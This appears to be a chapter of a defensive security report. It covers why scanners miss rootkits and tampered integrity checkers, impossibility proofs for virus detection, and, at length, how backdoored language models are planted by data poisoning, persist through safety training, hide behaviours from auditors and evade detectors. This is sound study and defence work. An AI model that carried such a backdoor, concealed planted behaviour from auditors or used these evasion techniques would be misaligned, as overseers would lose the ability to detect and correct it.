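A rootkit intercepts the information a scanner requests from the operating system. When the scanner requests a list of files, the rootkit removes its own files from the kernel's list before passing it on. If the rootkit has altered a file that the owner expects to find, it can return a saved copy of the original contents, so even the file's hash is correct. It can also edit the lists of running programs, network connections and user accounts. The scanner then correctly reports that it found nothing in the files it received. Newer detection patterns wouldn't help, because the rootkit would edit the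 data before the scanner could apply them.

Malware can also leave the files unhidden and tamper with the tool that checks them instead. Attackers did this to a tool from the software company Ivanti, and in 2024 Ivanti and CISA publicly disagreed about how far a pass from that tool could be trusted.

### The dispute over Ivanti's integrity checker

Ivanti Connect Secure is a gateway that employees use to reach their company's network from outside. Customers have limited access to the software inside it, so they depend on Ivanti's Integrity Checker Tool, which looks for changed or added files. Ivanti released the original tool on 31 March 2021, according to CISA's *Exploitation of Pulse Connect Secure Vulnerabilities* (2021). One version is built into the device. TechTarget reports that Ivanti released an external version in January 2024, after attackers manipulated the built-in one.

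Those attackers had been exploiting two previously unknown flaws since at least early December 2023. They planted web shells, which let an outsider run commands through the device's web server. CISA's *Threat Actors Exploit Multiple Vulnerabilities in Ivanti Connect Secure* (2024), a joint advisory with the FBI and agencies from four other countries, reports that both versions of the checker failed in real investigations. CISA found web shells on devices where the checker had reported no mismatches. One of the attackers' scripts added entries to the built-in checker's files so that periodic scans would miss the change. The attackers also overwrote files and changed timestamps to hide their activity.

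CISA then tested what such an attacker could do. Its researchers installed a free virtual version of the product on a closed network, broke in through the published flaws and took full control. Their access survived factory resets and upgrades, while the checker showed what looked like a clean installation. The hidden code was on an encrypted part of the disk, so to find it an administrator would have had to decrypt that part and compare it with a clean installation, which CISA said was not easy.

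Ivanti disputed the laboratory result, arguing that an attacker who tried the technique remotely on a customer's device would lose the connection to it, and that nobody, including CISA, had seen the technique succeed outside the laboratory. It considered customers safe if they had patched and then either reset a physical device or installed a new build of a virtual one. But CISA had tested a virtual device, and Ivanti acknowledged that factory resets of virtual devices had not worked consistently. The laboratory result may therefore be correct for virtual devices but weak evidence about physical ones.

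CISA says its researchers stole credentials, gained lasting control and bypassed the checker. It then says its investigators had seen "these specific techniques" in real incidents, but doesn't make clear whether any real attacker had survived a factory reset.

Ivanti and CISA disagreed less about the checker itself. Ivanti described it as a snapshot of the files present at one moment, designed around known attacks. It conceded that the tool can't necessarily detect an intruder who has returned the device to a clean state, which is much of what CISA had found. CISA still advised owners to run the latest external version, released two days before the advisory. That version gave customers an unencrypted copy of any new or changed files, so they no longer needed Ivanti's help to examine them.

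CISA was right that passing the check did not show that a device was free of intruders, because the agency had found web shells on devices that passed. In 2025, after attackers exploited another flaw in the product, CISA told owners to run the built-in checker and search connected systems, but to reset the device to factory settings even if they found nothing.

CISA's *MAR-25993211-r1.v1 Ivanti Connect Secure (RESURGE)* (March 2025) analyses RESURGE, malware from a Connect Secure device at a critical infrastructure organisation. The malware could alter the checker's scripts so that they no longer recorded changed or new files. It could also add the hashes of its altered files to the list of expected files, create a new pair of keys and sign the list again. It put the new public key on the device beside the list, so the signature check would pass even though the list had been altered. A companion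 program tampered with the device's logs.

RESURGE can survive reboots and alter the image from which the device starts. CISA's analysis does not report that it survives a factory reset, so that part of the 2024 dispute remains unsettled. On 26 February 2026, CISA issued an update explaining that RESURGE can stay dormant until its operator connects, which helps it evade routine scans and monitoring (AHA, *CISA report updates findings on RESURGE malware attacks*). According to CISA, it may still be on some devices without their owners' knowledge (Snow, 2026, *CISA Releases Update to its Malware Analysis Report on RESURGE Malware*).

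### Examining the machine from outside

Comparing two views of the same disk can expose a rootkit while the machine keeps running. One program lists the files through normal requests to the kernel. Another reads the raw disk and uses the file system's records to work out which files exist. If a file appears only in the raw view, something is probably hiding it, and the owner can notice this without a detection pattern.

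But both programs run on the infected machine, so a thorough rootkit can edit the raw data too and make the two views agree. The comparison also misses malware that doesn't hide, such as the altered file in LiteLLM 1.82.7, which would have appeared in both views. A busy server will also produce some false alarms, because programs create and delete files between the two readings.

To scan the disk without running the infected kernel, the owner shuts the machine down and starts it from a USB stick that holds a trusted operating system, or moves the disk to another machine. A rootkit on the disk is then a file that never runs, so it can't change what the scanner reads. The same scanner with the same detection patterns can now find files that the rootkit had hidden.

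Scanning the disk from a trusted operating system misses malware that exists only in memory, as FIRESTARTER did on a running firewall. Malware in the machine's firmware could also tamper with the trusted operating system, because the firmware starts it. Moving the disk to another machine and scanning it there avoids this tampering, but doesn't reveal what is in the original machine's firmware. If the disk is encrypted, the owner also needs the key.

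An investigator can look for malware in memory by copying the machine's memory to a file and analysing the copy elsewhere. The copy can contain running code that has no file on the disk, or programs that the operating system leaves out of its list of running programs. In the Ivanti investigations, CISA combined memory and disk analysis with the checker to identify malicious files. But the program that makes the copy usually runs on the suspect machine, where a rootkit can interfere with it. The copy also leaves out malware that has finished running or has not yet started.

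Copying memory for inspection is harder on an AI server. Copying two terabytes at one gigabyte a second would take about 33 minutes. The memory keeps changing during that time, so parts of the copy may be inconsistent with each other. The graphics processors also have their own memory, which an ordinary memory capture doesn't include.

If the suspect system is a virtual machine, investigators can inspect it from a lower layer. The hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines on a physical one, can pause the system and copy its memory and disk without running anything inside it. A rootkit inside the paused machine can't interfere with the copying. But the hypervisor copies only raw bytes, and an analysis program has to work out which of them describe a file or a running program. It does this partly from the kernel's records, which the rootkit could have altered before the pause.

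An inspection is only as reliable as the layers underneath the inspection tool. Malware in the hypervisor could falsify the copy of a virtual machine's memory that the tool examines, and malware in the firmware could falsify what the hypervisor reads. Some owners encrypt the virtual machine's memory so that a malicious hypervisor can't read it, but this also blocks legitimate inspection through the hypervisor.

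CISA advises gateway buyers to choose products they can restore from trusted media. If the software on a device can modify the tool that validates it, the only way to regain trust, in CISA's view, is to return the device to the manufacturer.

If the example company's gateway is a virtual machine, the company could copy its disk and memory with little interruption. To examine a physical vLLM server from separate media, the company would have to stop serving the model on that machine, so it would need a spare server or have to accept the outage.

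### Cohen's proof that no perfect detector exists

Even an investigator who has removed and decrypted the disk, and can read every byte on it reliably, still needs a scanner that can distinguish malicious programs from harmless ones. Cohen (1987) proved in *Computer Viruses* that no scanner can do this without error.

Cohen defines a virus as a program that can infect other programs by modifying them to include a copy of itself, possibly a changed one. His proof starts by assuming that a perfect detector exists:

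1. Suppose somebody has written a detector called D. Given any program at all, D eventually finishes and returns "yes" if the program is a virus and "no" if it isn't.
2. D is itself a program, so a programmer can include a copy of it in a new program called P. When P runs, it applies D to P's own code.
3. The programmer writes P to do the opposite of what D's result implies. If the result is "yes", P stops. If it is "no", P infects other programs.
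4. If D returns "yes", P stops without infecting anything. P is then not a virus, and D is wrong.
5. If D returns "no", P infects other programs. P is then a virus, and D is wrong again.
6. D has to return one or the other, so it is wrong about P. But D was supposed to be right about every program. Therefore D can't exist.

The proof also works for behavior other than copying. If P stole passwords after the detector returned "no", the same steps would show that no perfect detector of password-stealing programs can exist.

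The maker of detector D could add a special rule for P, but that makes a new detector, and a programmer can write another program that it misjudges. Combining ten scanners doesn't help either, since the combination is also a program. The proof also applies to language models that review code, even though their verdicts can vary between runs, because a reviewer that was always right would always give the same verdict on the same program.

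Cohen extends the argument to monitors that watch what programs do. He points out that a compiler building a new version of itself meets his definition of a virus, but only on particular inputs. To always predict when this would happen, a monitor would have to recognise those inputs by their appearance, and he had already shown that no program can do so reliably.

Cohen notes that any particular detection scheme can be evaded by some virus. Real attackers don't need to write anything as elaborate as P to evade a scanner. An attacker who has a copy of the scanner can test malware against it before releasing the malware.

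### A single virus that every detector gets wrong

Cohen was more optimistic about known viruses. He wrote that a suitable scheme can detect any particular virus, such as one that puts the number 1234567 in the first line of every file it infects. But Chess and White (2000) showed in *An Undetectable Computer Virus* that some viruses cannot be detected without errors, even by an analyst who has a sample and understands it completely.

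Chess and White treat a virus as a set of programs, each of which eventually produces all the others. A detector for that virus must finish running on every program and return "yes" for exactly the members of the set.

One example virus contains an internal test and spreads only if the test does not return "yes". When it spreads, it replaces the test in the new copy with a random program, which could be any detector that somebody might write. So for every detector, the virus has a possible version that runs that detector on its own code. The detector is wrong about that version whatever it returns. If it returns "yes", the program stops and is not a virus, and if it returns "no", the program spreads and is a version of the virus.

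Chess and White's result is stronger than Cohen's. Cohen showed that every detector gets some virus wrong, but it could be a different virus for each detector. Chess and White describe one virus that every detector gets wrong.

Their result still holds if the detector is allowed to flag programs infected with other viruses. The example needs an unlimited supply of random numbers, but they also give a version without random numbers that works through all possible programs in order. Their definition covers viruses that overwrite programs and some worms that spread as separate programs. It leaves out viruses that attach themselves to a program and let it keep working, but they expected to extend the proof to those.

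Chess and White expected little practical effect, and their reasoning is convincing. A scanner could ignore the internal test and look for the rest of the code, which stays the same. It would flag every version that spreads, along with some close relatives that stop before spreading. Those false alarms would hardly matter, because the harmless relatives are not on anyone's computer. Cohen's scheme for the virus with 1234567 in its first line has the same flaw, since it would also flag a harmless program with that number in its first line. His claim about known viruses is therefore true in the everyday sense of "detect" but not in the strict sense, which allows no false alarms.

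### Known viruses of limited length

Neither proof limits the size of a program or its running time. Real computers are finite, so a large enough detector could in principle work through every state that a small computer can reach. This is hopeless in practice, because a computer with one kilobyte of memory has about 10^2466 possible states. In 2003 Spinellis published a result about the much narrower task of recognising the versions of one known virus of limited length on a known type of system.

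A virus that never changes is easy to detect, because a standard search method needs at most N + M steps to find a pattern of M characters in a program of N characters. But some viruses rewrite themselves as they spread, and Spinellis proved that recognising such a virus reliably is, in the worst case, an NP-complete problem. A computer can check a proposed solution to such a problem quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds a solution quickly in every case.

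The proof links virus detection to a famous NP-complete problem called satisfiability. The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. One of Spinellis's examples amounts to "(A or B) and not A". His imaginary virus carries the formula, a counter and a record of whether any combination has worked so far. Each generation tries the next combination:

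| Generation | A | B | Value of the formula | Record passed on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | False | False | False | False |
| 2 | True | False | False | False |
| 3 | False | True | True | True |
| 4 | True | True | False | True |

Suppose a detector examines a program with the same formula, a finished counter and the record "true". That program is a version of the virus only if some combination makes the formula true. In this example it is, because the third combination does. A detector that was always right and always fast would therefore solve satisfiability quickly for any formula, which most computer scientists believe no method can do.

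A formula with 60 variables has 2^60 combinations, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need more than 36 years to try them all. Cleverer methods solve many formulas much faster, so the result concerns only the hardest cases. Unlike Cohen's proof, it also leaves open the possibility that an error-free detector could exist, though such a detector might take far too long to run.

Spinellis pointed out that a detector could run in time proportional to the program's length if it flagged every program containing the virus's fixed part. It would raise false alarms on programs whose counter or record the virus could never produce, but most users would tolerate those. He was less sure about the future, because if viruses changed enough, scanners might have to rely on patterns so short that many harmless files contained them. He estimated that an 18-gigabyte disk full of music would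 probably contain any given four-byte pattern by chance, and large model files can be bigger than that.

### What the proofs leave possible

The proofs have different conditions:

| Result | Question for the detector | What the detector must achieve | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cohen, 1987 | Is this program a virus? | It always finishes and never errs | No such detector exists |
| Chess and White, 2000 | Is this program a version of one particular virus? | It always finishes, catches every version and flags no uninfected program | For some viruses, no such detector exists |
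| Spinellis, 2003 | Is this program a version of one known virus of limited length, on a known type of system? | It never errs and is always fast | For some viruses, no such detector exists unless every NP-complete problem has a fast solution |

As Chess and White note, a buyer can therefore reject any claim that a product correctly detects all viruses, known and unknown, without having to study the product. But all three results rule out only detectors that never err, and the programs that a real detector gets wrong may be ones that no owner will ever encounter. An owner can accept more false alarms, refuse files that can contain programs, or compare files with a trusted reference instead of judging what the files do.

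A checker that rejects everything never misses an infection, and an allowlist makes this policy usable by letting only approved programs run. CISA recommends allowlisting partly because antivirus programs can miss malware that is compressed, encrypted or disguised. But someone has to decide what goes on the list. The example company uses LiteLLM, which has about 52 stable releases a year, and vLLM, which has about 26, so an engineer would have to approve about 78 releases a year, not counting libraries. The engineer could also approve a malicious release by mistake.

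Cohen warned that cautious rules tend to make a system less and less usable, because they also block things people legitimately need to share. The company's engineers would probably start approving releases without examining them, and the list would then protect little better than automatic updates do now.

The coding agent is a harder case because it writes and runs new programs all day, none of which are on the list. The company could list the program that runs Python code, but then any Python program could run. Cohen pointed out that an interpreter can stay unchanged while the programs it runs become infected. Similarly, the agent's software can be exactly what the vendor released while the agent follows a malicious instruction from a skill or its own memory.

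Restricting file formats often takes less work. Cohen's example is a system that can only display files and therefore can't be infected by them. A safetensors file is almost as limited. A program can check exactly whether its header is valid and whether the positions listed there fit inside the file. The proofs don't rule out this check, because it doesn't require predicting what a program will do.

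If the publisher of the example company's model offers safetensors files, the company loses nothing by refusing pickle files. Otherwise, it has to convert the model on an isolated machine or choose another model. It also has to give up models that need the publisher's own code. A similar rule for plug-ins would allow text-only skills but no hooks, so engineers would lose any useful work the hooks did.

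Even with a strict format, the weights can contain a backdoor and the loader can have a bug. Spinellis warned that one such bug, a buffer overflow, can make a program execute part of a data file, so a picture or piece of music could carry malicious code.

The proofs don't apply to comparing files with a trusted reference, since two hashes either match or differ. Spinellis notes that this method depends on a system known to be clean and can't check software of unknown origin. The example company would spend most of its effort keeping the references up to date. It would have to pin its versions, record which hashes belong on each machine, and record new hashes for every approved update. Any hash that someone forgot to update would cause a false alarm.

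The company would have to store the reference hashes where the gateway and the vLLM server can't change them, and run the comparison from outside those machines. Otherwise malware could replace the hashes, as RESURGE could on Ivanti's devices. The agent's memory and the saved conversations have no published version to compare with, so the company would have to pay someone to review new entries, or stop the agent from keeping a memory and leave unreviewed conversations out of the training data.

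## Testing model weights for a backdoor

The example company could accept only safetensors files, pin the commit and match every hash, and still serve a model with a backdoor. A file scanner can't solve this problem, because a backdoor in the weights need not involve any malicious code. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats model backdoors as a separate problem from malware. The backdoor is part of the same weights the model uses for ordinary tasks, such as writing a letter, so there is no separate piece for a detection pattern to match.

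The attacker may not need access to the publisher's computers. Language models learn from huge collections of web pages, so an attacker can publish poisoned pages and wait for a developer to collect them. In 2025 Souly and colleagues found that about 250 documents can implant a backdoor. *The Trigger in the Haystack*, by the Microsoft researchers Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), reports that this number stays nearly constant even for large models, in both the original training and fine-tuning. A bigger training set therefore does little to weaken the poison. In a collection of 100 million documents, 250 would be one in 400,000, and an inspector who read 10,000 at random would have about a 2.5 per cent chance of seeing any of them. For the example company's planned fine-tuning run, a few hundred conversations from one determined user might be enough to implant a backdoor.

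Four kinds of test look for a backdoor in the finished model:

| Test | What the tester needs | What a pass shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Behavioural testing | The ability to send prompts | The model behaved well on those prompts |
| Reconstructing the trigger | The weights, and usually some idea of the harmful behaviour | The search found no trigger of the kinds it can construct |
| Examining internal activity | The weights, and usually examples of triggered behaviour | None of the prompts examined produced the activity that the detector recognises |
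| Comparing with another version | Both sets of weights, and a reason to trust one of them | The two versions responded alike to the prompts compared |

A customer who rents a model over the internet can usually run only behavioural tests. The example company has the weights, so it can run all four. It should test the exact version it will serve, because a compiler that adapts a model to particular hardware can also introduce a backdoor.

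### A million harmless answers

Suppose the company sends the model a million prompts, drawn at random from those expected in normal use, and finds nothing malicious in the answers. If a fraction *p* of such prompts contained the trigger, the chance that none of the million would contain it is (1 − *p*)^1,000,000, which is 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.000003. The company can therefore be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about three in a million such prompts contain the trigger.

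This is useful evidence against a backdoor with a common trigger, but a rarer trigger could still cause harm. If the company handles 100,000 prompts a day, a trigger at that limit would turn up about twice a week. The limit also holds only if the model always acts on the trigger and the reviewer recognises every malicious answer. If the backdoor worked only half the time, the limit would double to six in a million.

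The calculation does not cover an input that only the attacker would send. Suppose the trigger is a sequence of five arbitrary tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads as units. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which many current models exceed, there are about 3.4 × 10^22 such sequences, and trying them all at a billion prompts a second would take about a million years. Customers would almost never type the trigger by accident, but the attacker could use it every day. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) also cites a backdoor triggered by short strings spread over a conversation, which a test that sends one prompt at a time would miss.

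Testers can do better than random prompts. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted hidden behaviours in 56 language models and trained the models not to disclose them. They had an AI agent investigate the models with various tools, and the most effective tools used other models to write varied prompts for the suspect model. Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models that had learned it from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that had learned it from demonstrations. Better adversarial training, which taught models to resist the auditor, made the audit harder still. An owner doesn't know which method an attacker used, so an auditor's success rate on a benchmark may not apply to the owner's model.

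The planted behaviour can also be too weak for a fair test of a detection method. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models, keeping only those that showed their planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Seven qualified. The paper's detection method, which involves fine-tuning a limited set of the model's parameters, worked on all seven. This is a good result for strong, reliable backdoors, but it doesn't cover the weaker ones that the screening removed.

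### Working backwards to the trigger

Rather than hope that a test prompt contains the trigger, a tester can try to reconstruct it from the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner for this that uses a weakness of backdoored models, which often memorise the poisoned examples they learned from. It works in four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue writing. It does this with 510 different settings. A backdoored model often reproduces its poisoned training examples, trigger included.
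2. It collects the pieces of text that recur most often in the output.
3. It places each piece in front of a few ordinary questions. A real trigger tends to make the answer more predictable and very different from the normal one, and the model processes it almost separately from the question.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and measures how much each one changes the model's answers. If the change is large enough, it reports a backdoor.

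The scanner needs to recover only part of the trigger. In the smallest model tested, one token of a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had made themselves. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models (87.8 per cent) in which the trigger produced a fixed sentence, and five of the six in which it produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but by the same calculation as for the million prompts, that result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 21 per cent.

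The 41 models also shared one trigger and one response, so the 87.8 per cent was measured on a single simple backdoor planted in many models. The scanner's search needs no knowledge of the harmful behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues say this of the whole scanner, but its last step used one score for fixed sentences and another, based on a code checker, for insecure code. An owner worried about a model that leaks customer data might have to write a third score. The researchers warn that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger. Microsoft says the scanner may miss some other types of backdoor and recommends using it alongside other defences.

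The method depends on the model having memorised its poisoned examples, and the degree of memorisation varies. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the method on their own backdoored model and found only weak evidence of such memorisation.

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports worse results from a much larger test, for which the researchers made about 800 backdoored models with one to 70 billion parameters. They assumed that the defender has the weights and knows which harmful behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean copy of the model. Three methods searched for the trigger by repeatedly adjusting a prompt to make that behaviour more likely. None ever found the planted trigger. Instead, they found jailbreaks, strings that get a model to drop its refusals whether or not it has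 a backdoor.

In a simpler method, researchers tried about 24,000 candidate tokens one at a time, and the paper reports that this recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective. But they had added the planted trigger to the list, so the result shows that a tester would usually recognise the trigger after trying it, which is easier than finding it. The number of answers needed also grows quickly with the length of the trigger. Trying 24,000 single tokens on 150 prompts each takes 3.6 million answers, while trying every pair would take about 86 billion.

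*Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a blog post by Hughes, Xing and colleagues, reports a method that measures how sharply each token disturbs the weights that carry out refusals. The method recovered the trigger 42 per cent of the time, compared with zero for the prompt-adjusting methods. The researchers call the backdoors they tested naive.

Hughes and colleagues also argue that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants it to do. Every model has many harmless rules that work like backdoors, such as replying in Spanish when a prompt asks for Spanish, and a tool that looked for any such rule would flag them all. Microsoft's scanner is a partial counterexample because it found triggers without being told the attacker's goal, but someone still has to decide whether the behaviour it uncovers is malicious.

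*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a scanner that its developers tested on three backdoored models and five clean ones, without specifying what to look for. The scanner found anomalies in clean models too and rated them "suspicious". Because it never rates a model clean, an owner can't use it to confirm that a model has no backdoor.

Careless attackers may leave other signs. Many of the models in ToxScreen became easy to jailbreak with many different strings, and their scores on a test of truthfulness changed by −7.5 to +10 points. A model that is unusually easy to jailbreak deserves a closer look, even if nobody finds a trigger.

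### The TrojAI results

TrojAI was a multi-year programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Teams submitted backdoor detectors, and the programme's testers ran them on models the teams had not seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when there is a set of reference models for comparison, but it became much less effective on large models. Trigger reconstruction needs more computing but was arguably the most successful approach.

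The testers scored each detector by the chance that it would rate a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. In a 2024 round on language models, the best detectors from four teams all scored 1.

Backdoored models were included in that round only if they responded to their triggers more than 95 per cent of the time. The testers later ran the same four detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors. The scores varied widely, and the worst were close to guessing. Weaker backdoors don't always defeat detectors, since they had lowered the median score by less than 0.05 in an earlier round on question-answering models. Twelve models are also too few for a precise estimate. But a perfect score in a competition doesn't guarantee a good result on backdoors that differ from those in the competition.

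An attacker can make good use of an unreliable backdoor. If a trigger works one time in five and the attacker can try ten times, the chance of at least one success is about 89 per cent.

TrojAI's detectors also raised false alarms because clean models can learn accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit some of these shortcuts much like a planted trigger, so a detector that flags such a model has found a real weakness, even though nobody planted it. Better engineering may not remove this cause of false alarms.

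Reese and colleagues conclude that traditional detection is obsolete and computationally infeasible for large language models because possible text inputs are so varied and new attacks so subtle. This may well be right for abstract triggers, such as a topic or the tone of a conversation, but it goes too far for fixed phrases, since Microsoft's scanner found most of them in models of up to 14 billion parameters. TrojAI itself left AI agents and models with more than seven billion parameters largely untested.

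### Examining internal activity

As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect from these numbers whether a backdoor is active. The TrojAI testers trained probes on 40 models with planted backdoors. On the same scale from 0.5 to 1, the best probe for each backdoor scored 0.935 on average. The results depended mostly on how the testers had planted the backdoor. The average was 0.998 when the model had been trained to give the harmful response immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later in the text.

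*LLM Forensics* (2026) reports similar success in models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Internal features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. However, the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the language switch, so turning them off would not always disable the backdoor.

In both experiments the researchers knew the triggers and could show examples to the detector, which an owner can't do for an unknown backdoor. In another TrojAI experiment, researchers looked for backdoor features with sparse autoencoders, which learn to split a model's activity into separate features without labelled examples. They could not conclude that they had found any backdoor features.

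*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites probes that scored above 0.99 in controlled experiments, including some trained only on general pairs of statements that did not reveal the trigger. The paper cautions that the probes might fail on a different family of models, or on a backdoor trained to evade a known probe.

A probe can check only the prompts that the model receives, so it is more useful as an alarm on a running system than as a test before installation. If the example company ran a probe alongside its model, the alarm might go off the first time the attacker used the trigger. A long record without alarms could just mean that the attacker had not used the trigger yet.

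### Comparing a model with another version

Comparing a publisher's new weights with the old ones number by number doesn't help much, since an ordinary round of training can change billions of them slightly. Haselhorst and colleagues compare activations instead.

In one method, researchers start with a public model that they assume is clean, which need not belong to the same family as the suspect model. They run roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts through the suspect, record its activations, and fine-tune the clean model until its activations match. Because the prompts don't contain the trigger, the clean model learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not the backdoor. The researchers then run new prompts through both models and rank the prompts by how much the two models' activations differ. A person reads the top-ranked prompts for clues to the trigger.

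In one test, the suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. Prompts with this trigger differed from the ordinary level by about 200 standard deviations. Near misses, which resembled the trigger but should not activate the backdoor, differed by about four. An owner who doesn't know the trigger will probably have only near misses to test with, and they don't always stand out. For a backdoor triggered by openly racist prompts, near misses differed by less than one standard deviation.

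The researchers also scored the whole ranking, with 1 meaning that the prompts most closely related to the backdoor came first. Using the plain difference between activations, the rankings for eight backdoors scored between 0.40 and 0.91, much better than the 0.17 to 0.31 expected from a random order. However, the researchers helped the method a little. They describe their 5,180 test prompts as written without knowledge of the triggers, but they specified a few groups of prompts close to the triggers by hand because they expected any large collection to contain such prompts. An owner who doesn't know the trigger can't do this and has to hope that the collection already includes some.

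The example company could use the version it already runs as the reference for a new one. This might reveal a backdoor that arrived with the update. But if both versions contained the same backdoor, their activations would probably match even on the trigger, and the comparison would not reveal it.

### Backdoors that survive further training

Further training may not remove a backdoor that a model's owner can't find. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models, and the backdoors survived standard safety training methods, including training on good examples and rewarding good answers. Hubinger's team also tried adversarial training, which searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains the model not to respond to them. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, this made the backdoors harder to detect.

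Later work is more encouraging about specialised methods. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a form of adversarial training, applied to the model's internal activity, that made backdoors easier to remove from the tested models without knowledge of the trigger. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues describe a method in which the defender adds known backdoors to the suspect model. The unknown backdoor then tends to group with the known ones in the model's internal representation, and the method uses this grouping to remove it. The *Sleeper Agents* result therefore holds for ordinary safety training but not for every kind of further training. Reese and colleagues still regard complete removal without damage to the model as unsolved, because a defender can't be certain that nothing remains.

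Further training can even activate a backdoor. *You Are the Trigger* cites work from 2026 in which fine-tuning itself is the trigger. If the example company's model had such a backdoor, it could pass every behavioural test before the planned fine-tuning run and turn malicious afterwards. The company should therefore repeat its tests on the fine-tuned model.

Other backdoors are in the model's structure, which determines what calculations the model performs and in what order. Ordinary retraining changes the weights but not the structure, so a step that an attacker added to detect a trigger can remain even if the owner replaces every weight.

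*Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) describes a detector for backdoors of this kind in models that handle pictures and text. In one task, the detector caught 92.4 per cent of the manipulated inputs but flagged 9.93 per cent of harmless ones. In another, it caught all 500 triggered prompts and flagged 2.6 per cent of harmless ones. At 100,000 harmless prompts a day, even the lower rate would produce about 2,600 false alarms.

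Checking the model's structure directly is usually easier, because its description is far smaller than the weights and an engineer can compare it with a trusted version. The example company avoids much of this risk by using vLLM's own code for the structure, as long as that code is clean.

### A backdoor that no efficient test can find

All these detectors look for traces that known backdoors happen to leave. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* whether a skilled attacker could leave none. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that sorts loan applications into approvals and refusals. The company wants to sell applicants a way to guarantee approval.

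The company first trains an honest classifier, then creates a pair of keys for digital signatures. It keeps the private key and adds a component containing the public key to the classifier. This component checks whether some insignificant details of each application, such as the last digits of the loan amount, form a valid digital signature on the rest. If they do, the classifier gives the answer the company wants, and otherwise it gives the honest answer. The company can use the private key to adjust any application slightly so that it passes.

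The bank can test the classifier by submitting applications and reading the answers, but if the signature scheme is secure, no efficient test of this kind can find even one application on which the backdoored and honest classifiers differ. Any such application must contain a valid digital signature, and forging one without the private key would take an unrealistic amount of computing. Seeing applications that the company has already adjusted doesn't help the bank make another. The million-prompt calculation remains correct, but its limit of three in a million is useless here because the true frequency of the trigger would be far lower.

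This argument doesn't cover a bank that can examine the weights, since the bank might notice the component that checks signatures. The paper has a separate proof for that case, but only for two fairly simple types of model. One learns from a large set of random wave-like functions of the input, and the other is a neural network with a single hidden layer. The attacker uses the correct training method and data, and replaces only the random numbers that training starts from. The replacements look random but contain a secret pattern that works as the backdoor. Even someone with the weights and the training data can't efficiently distinguish the result from an honestly trained model.

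Unlike Cohen's proof about viruses, these results depend on unproven assumptions. The proof that testing inputs and outputs fails assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which almost every secure internet connection already relies on. The result for random wave-like functions assumes that certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. The result for neural networks assumes that it is hard to find a small group of points, all connected to each other, hidden in a large random network of points. Cryptographers generally believe these assumptions. However, the paper doesn't extend its proofs about visible weights to other popular training methods, so those proofs don't cover today's large language models.

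The attacker in these proofs also trains the model. Someone who only adds poisoned documents to the training data doesn't control the random numbers, and Goldwasser and colleagues think backdoors made this way would probably not be undetectable in their strict sense. This is consistent with Microsoft's scanner detecting most of its poisoned models.

Further training may not remove a backdoor from the bank's classifier. The paper shows that a signature-based backdoor can persist through the usual method of adjusting weights, but leaves open whether backdoors hidden in random numbers can. Adding random noise to each application before the classifier processes it could spoil the hidden signature, but the bank has to know roughly how much the attacker changes an application. An attacker who knew how much noise to expect could design a backdoor that withstands it.

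*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) showed that an owner can sometimes remove the effect of a backdoor without detecting it. The idea comes from problems where the answer for one input can be worked out from the answers for other, random inputs. Suppose a model should multiply numbers by three, but an attacker has made it give a wrong answer for 7. The owner picks a random number, say 41, and asks the model about 41 and 48 (41 + 7). The answers should be 123 and 144, and subtracting the first from the second gives 21, the correct answer for 7. The model never receives 7, so the backdoor stays inactive. The attacker can't predict the random number, so the method nearly always works as long as the model is right on nearly all inputs.

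The defence needs no access to the weights, so it works even against a backdoor that nobody could find in them. But it requires the correct answers to have a suitable mathematical structure. Multiplication has such a structure, but there is no obvious way to reconstruct a good reply to a customer's letter by combining replies to random other letters. So for the example company's language model, this defence is mostly a topic for future research.

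*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), by Christiano and colleagues, examines more generally when defence is possible. In its setup, the attack must work for a trigger chosen at random, so the attacker can't pick one that is easy to hide. If computing time is unlimited, defending a class of models is exactly as hard as learning that class from examples. If time is limited, defence is easier than learning for some classes, but impossible for classes rich enough to support obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that it still works but nobody can tell how.

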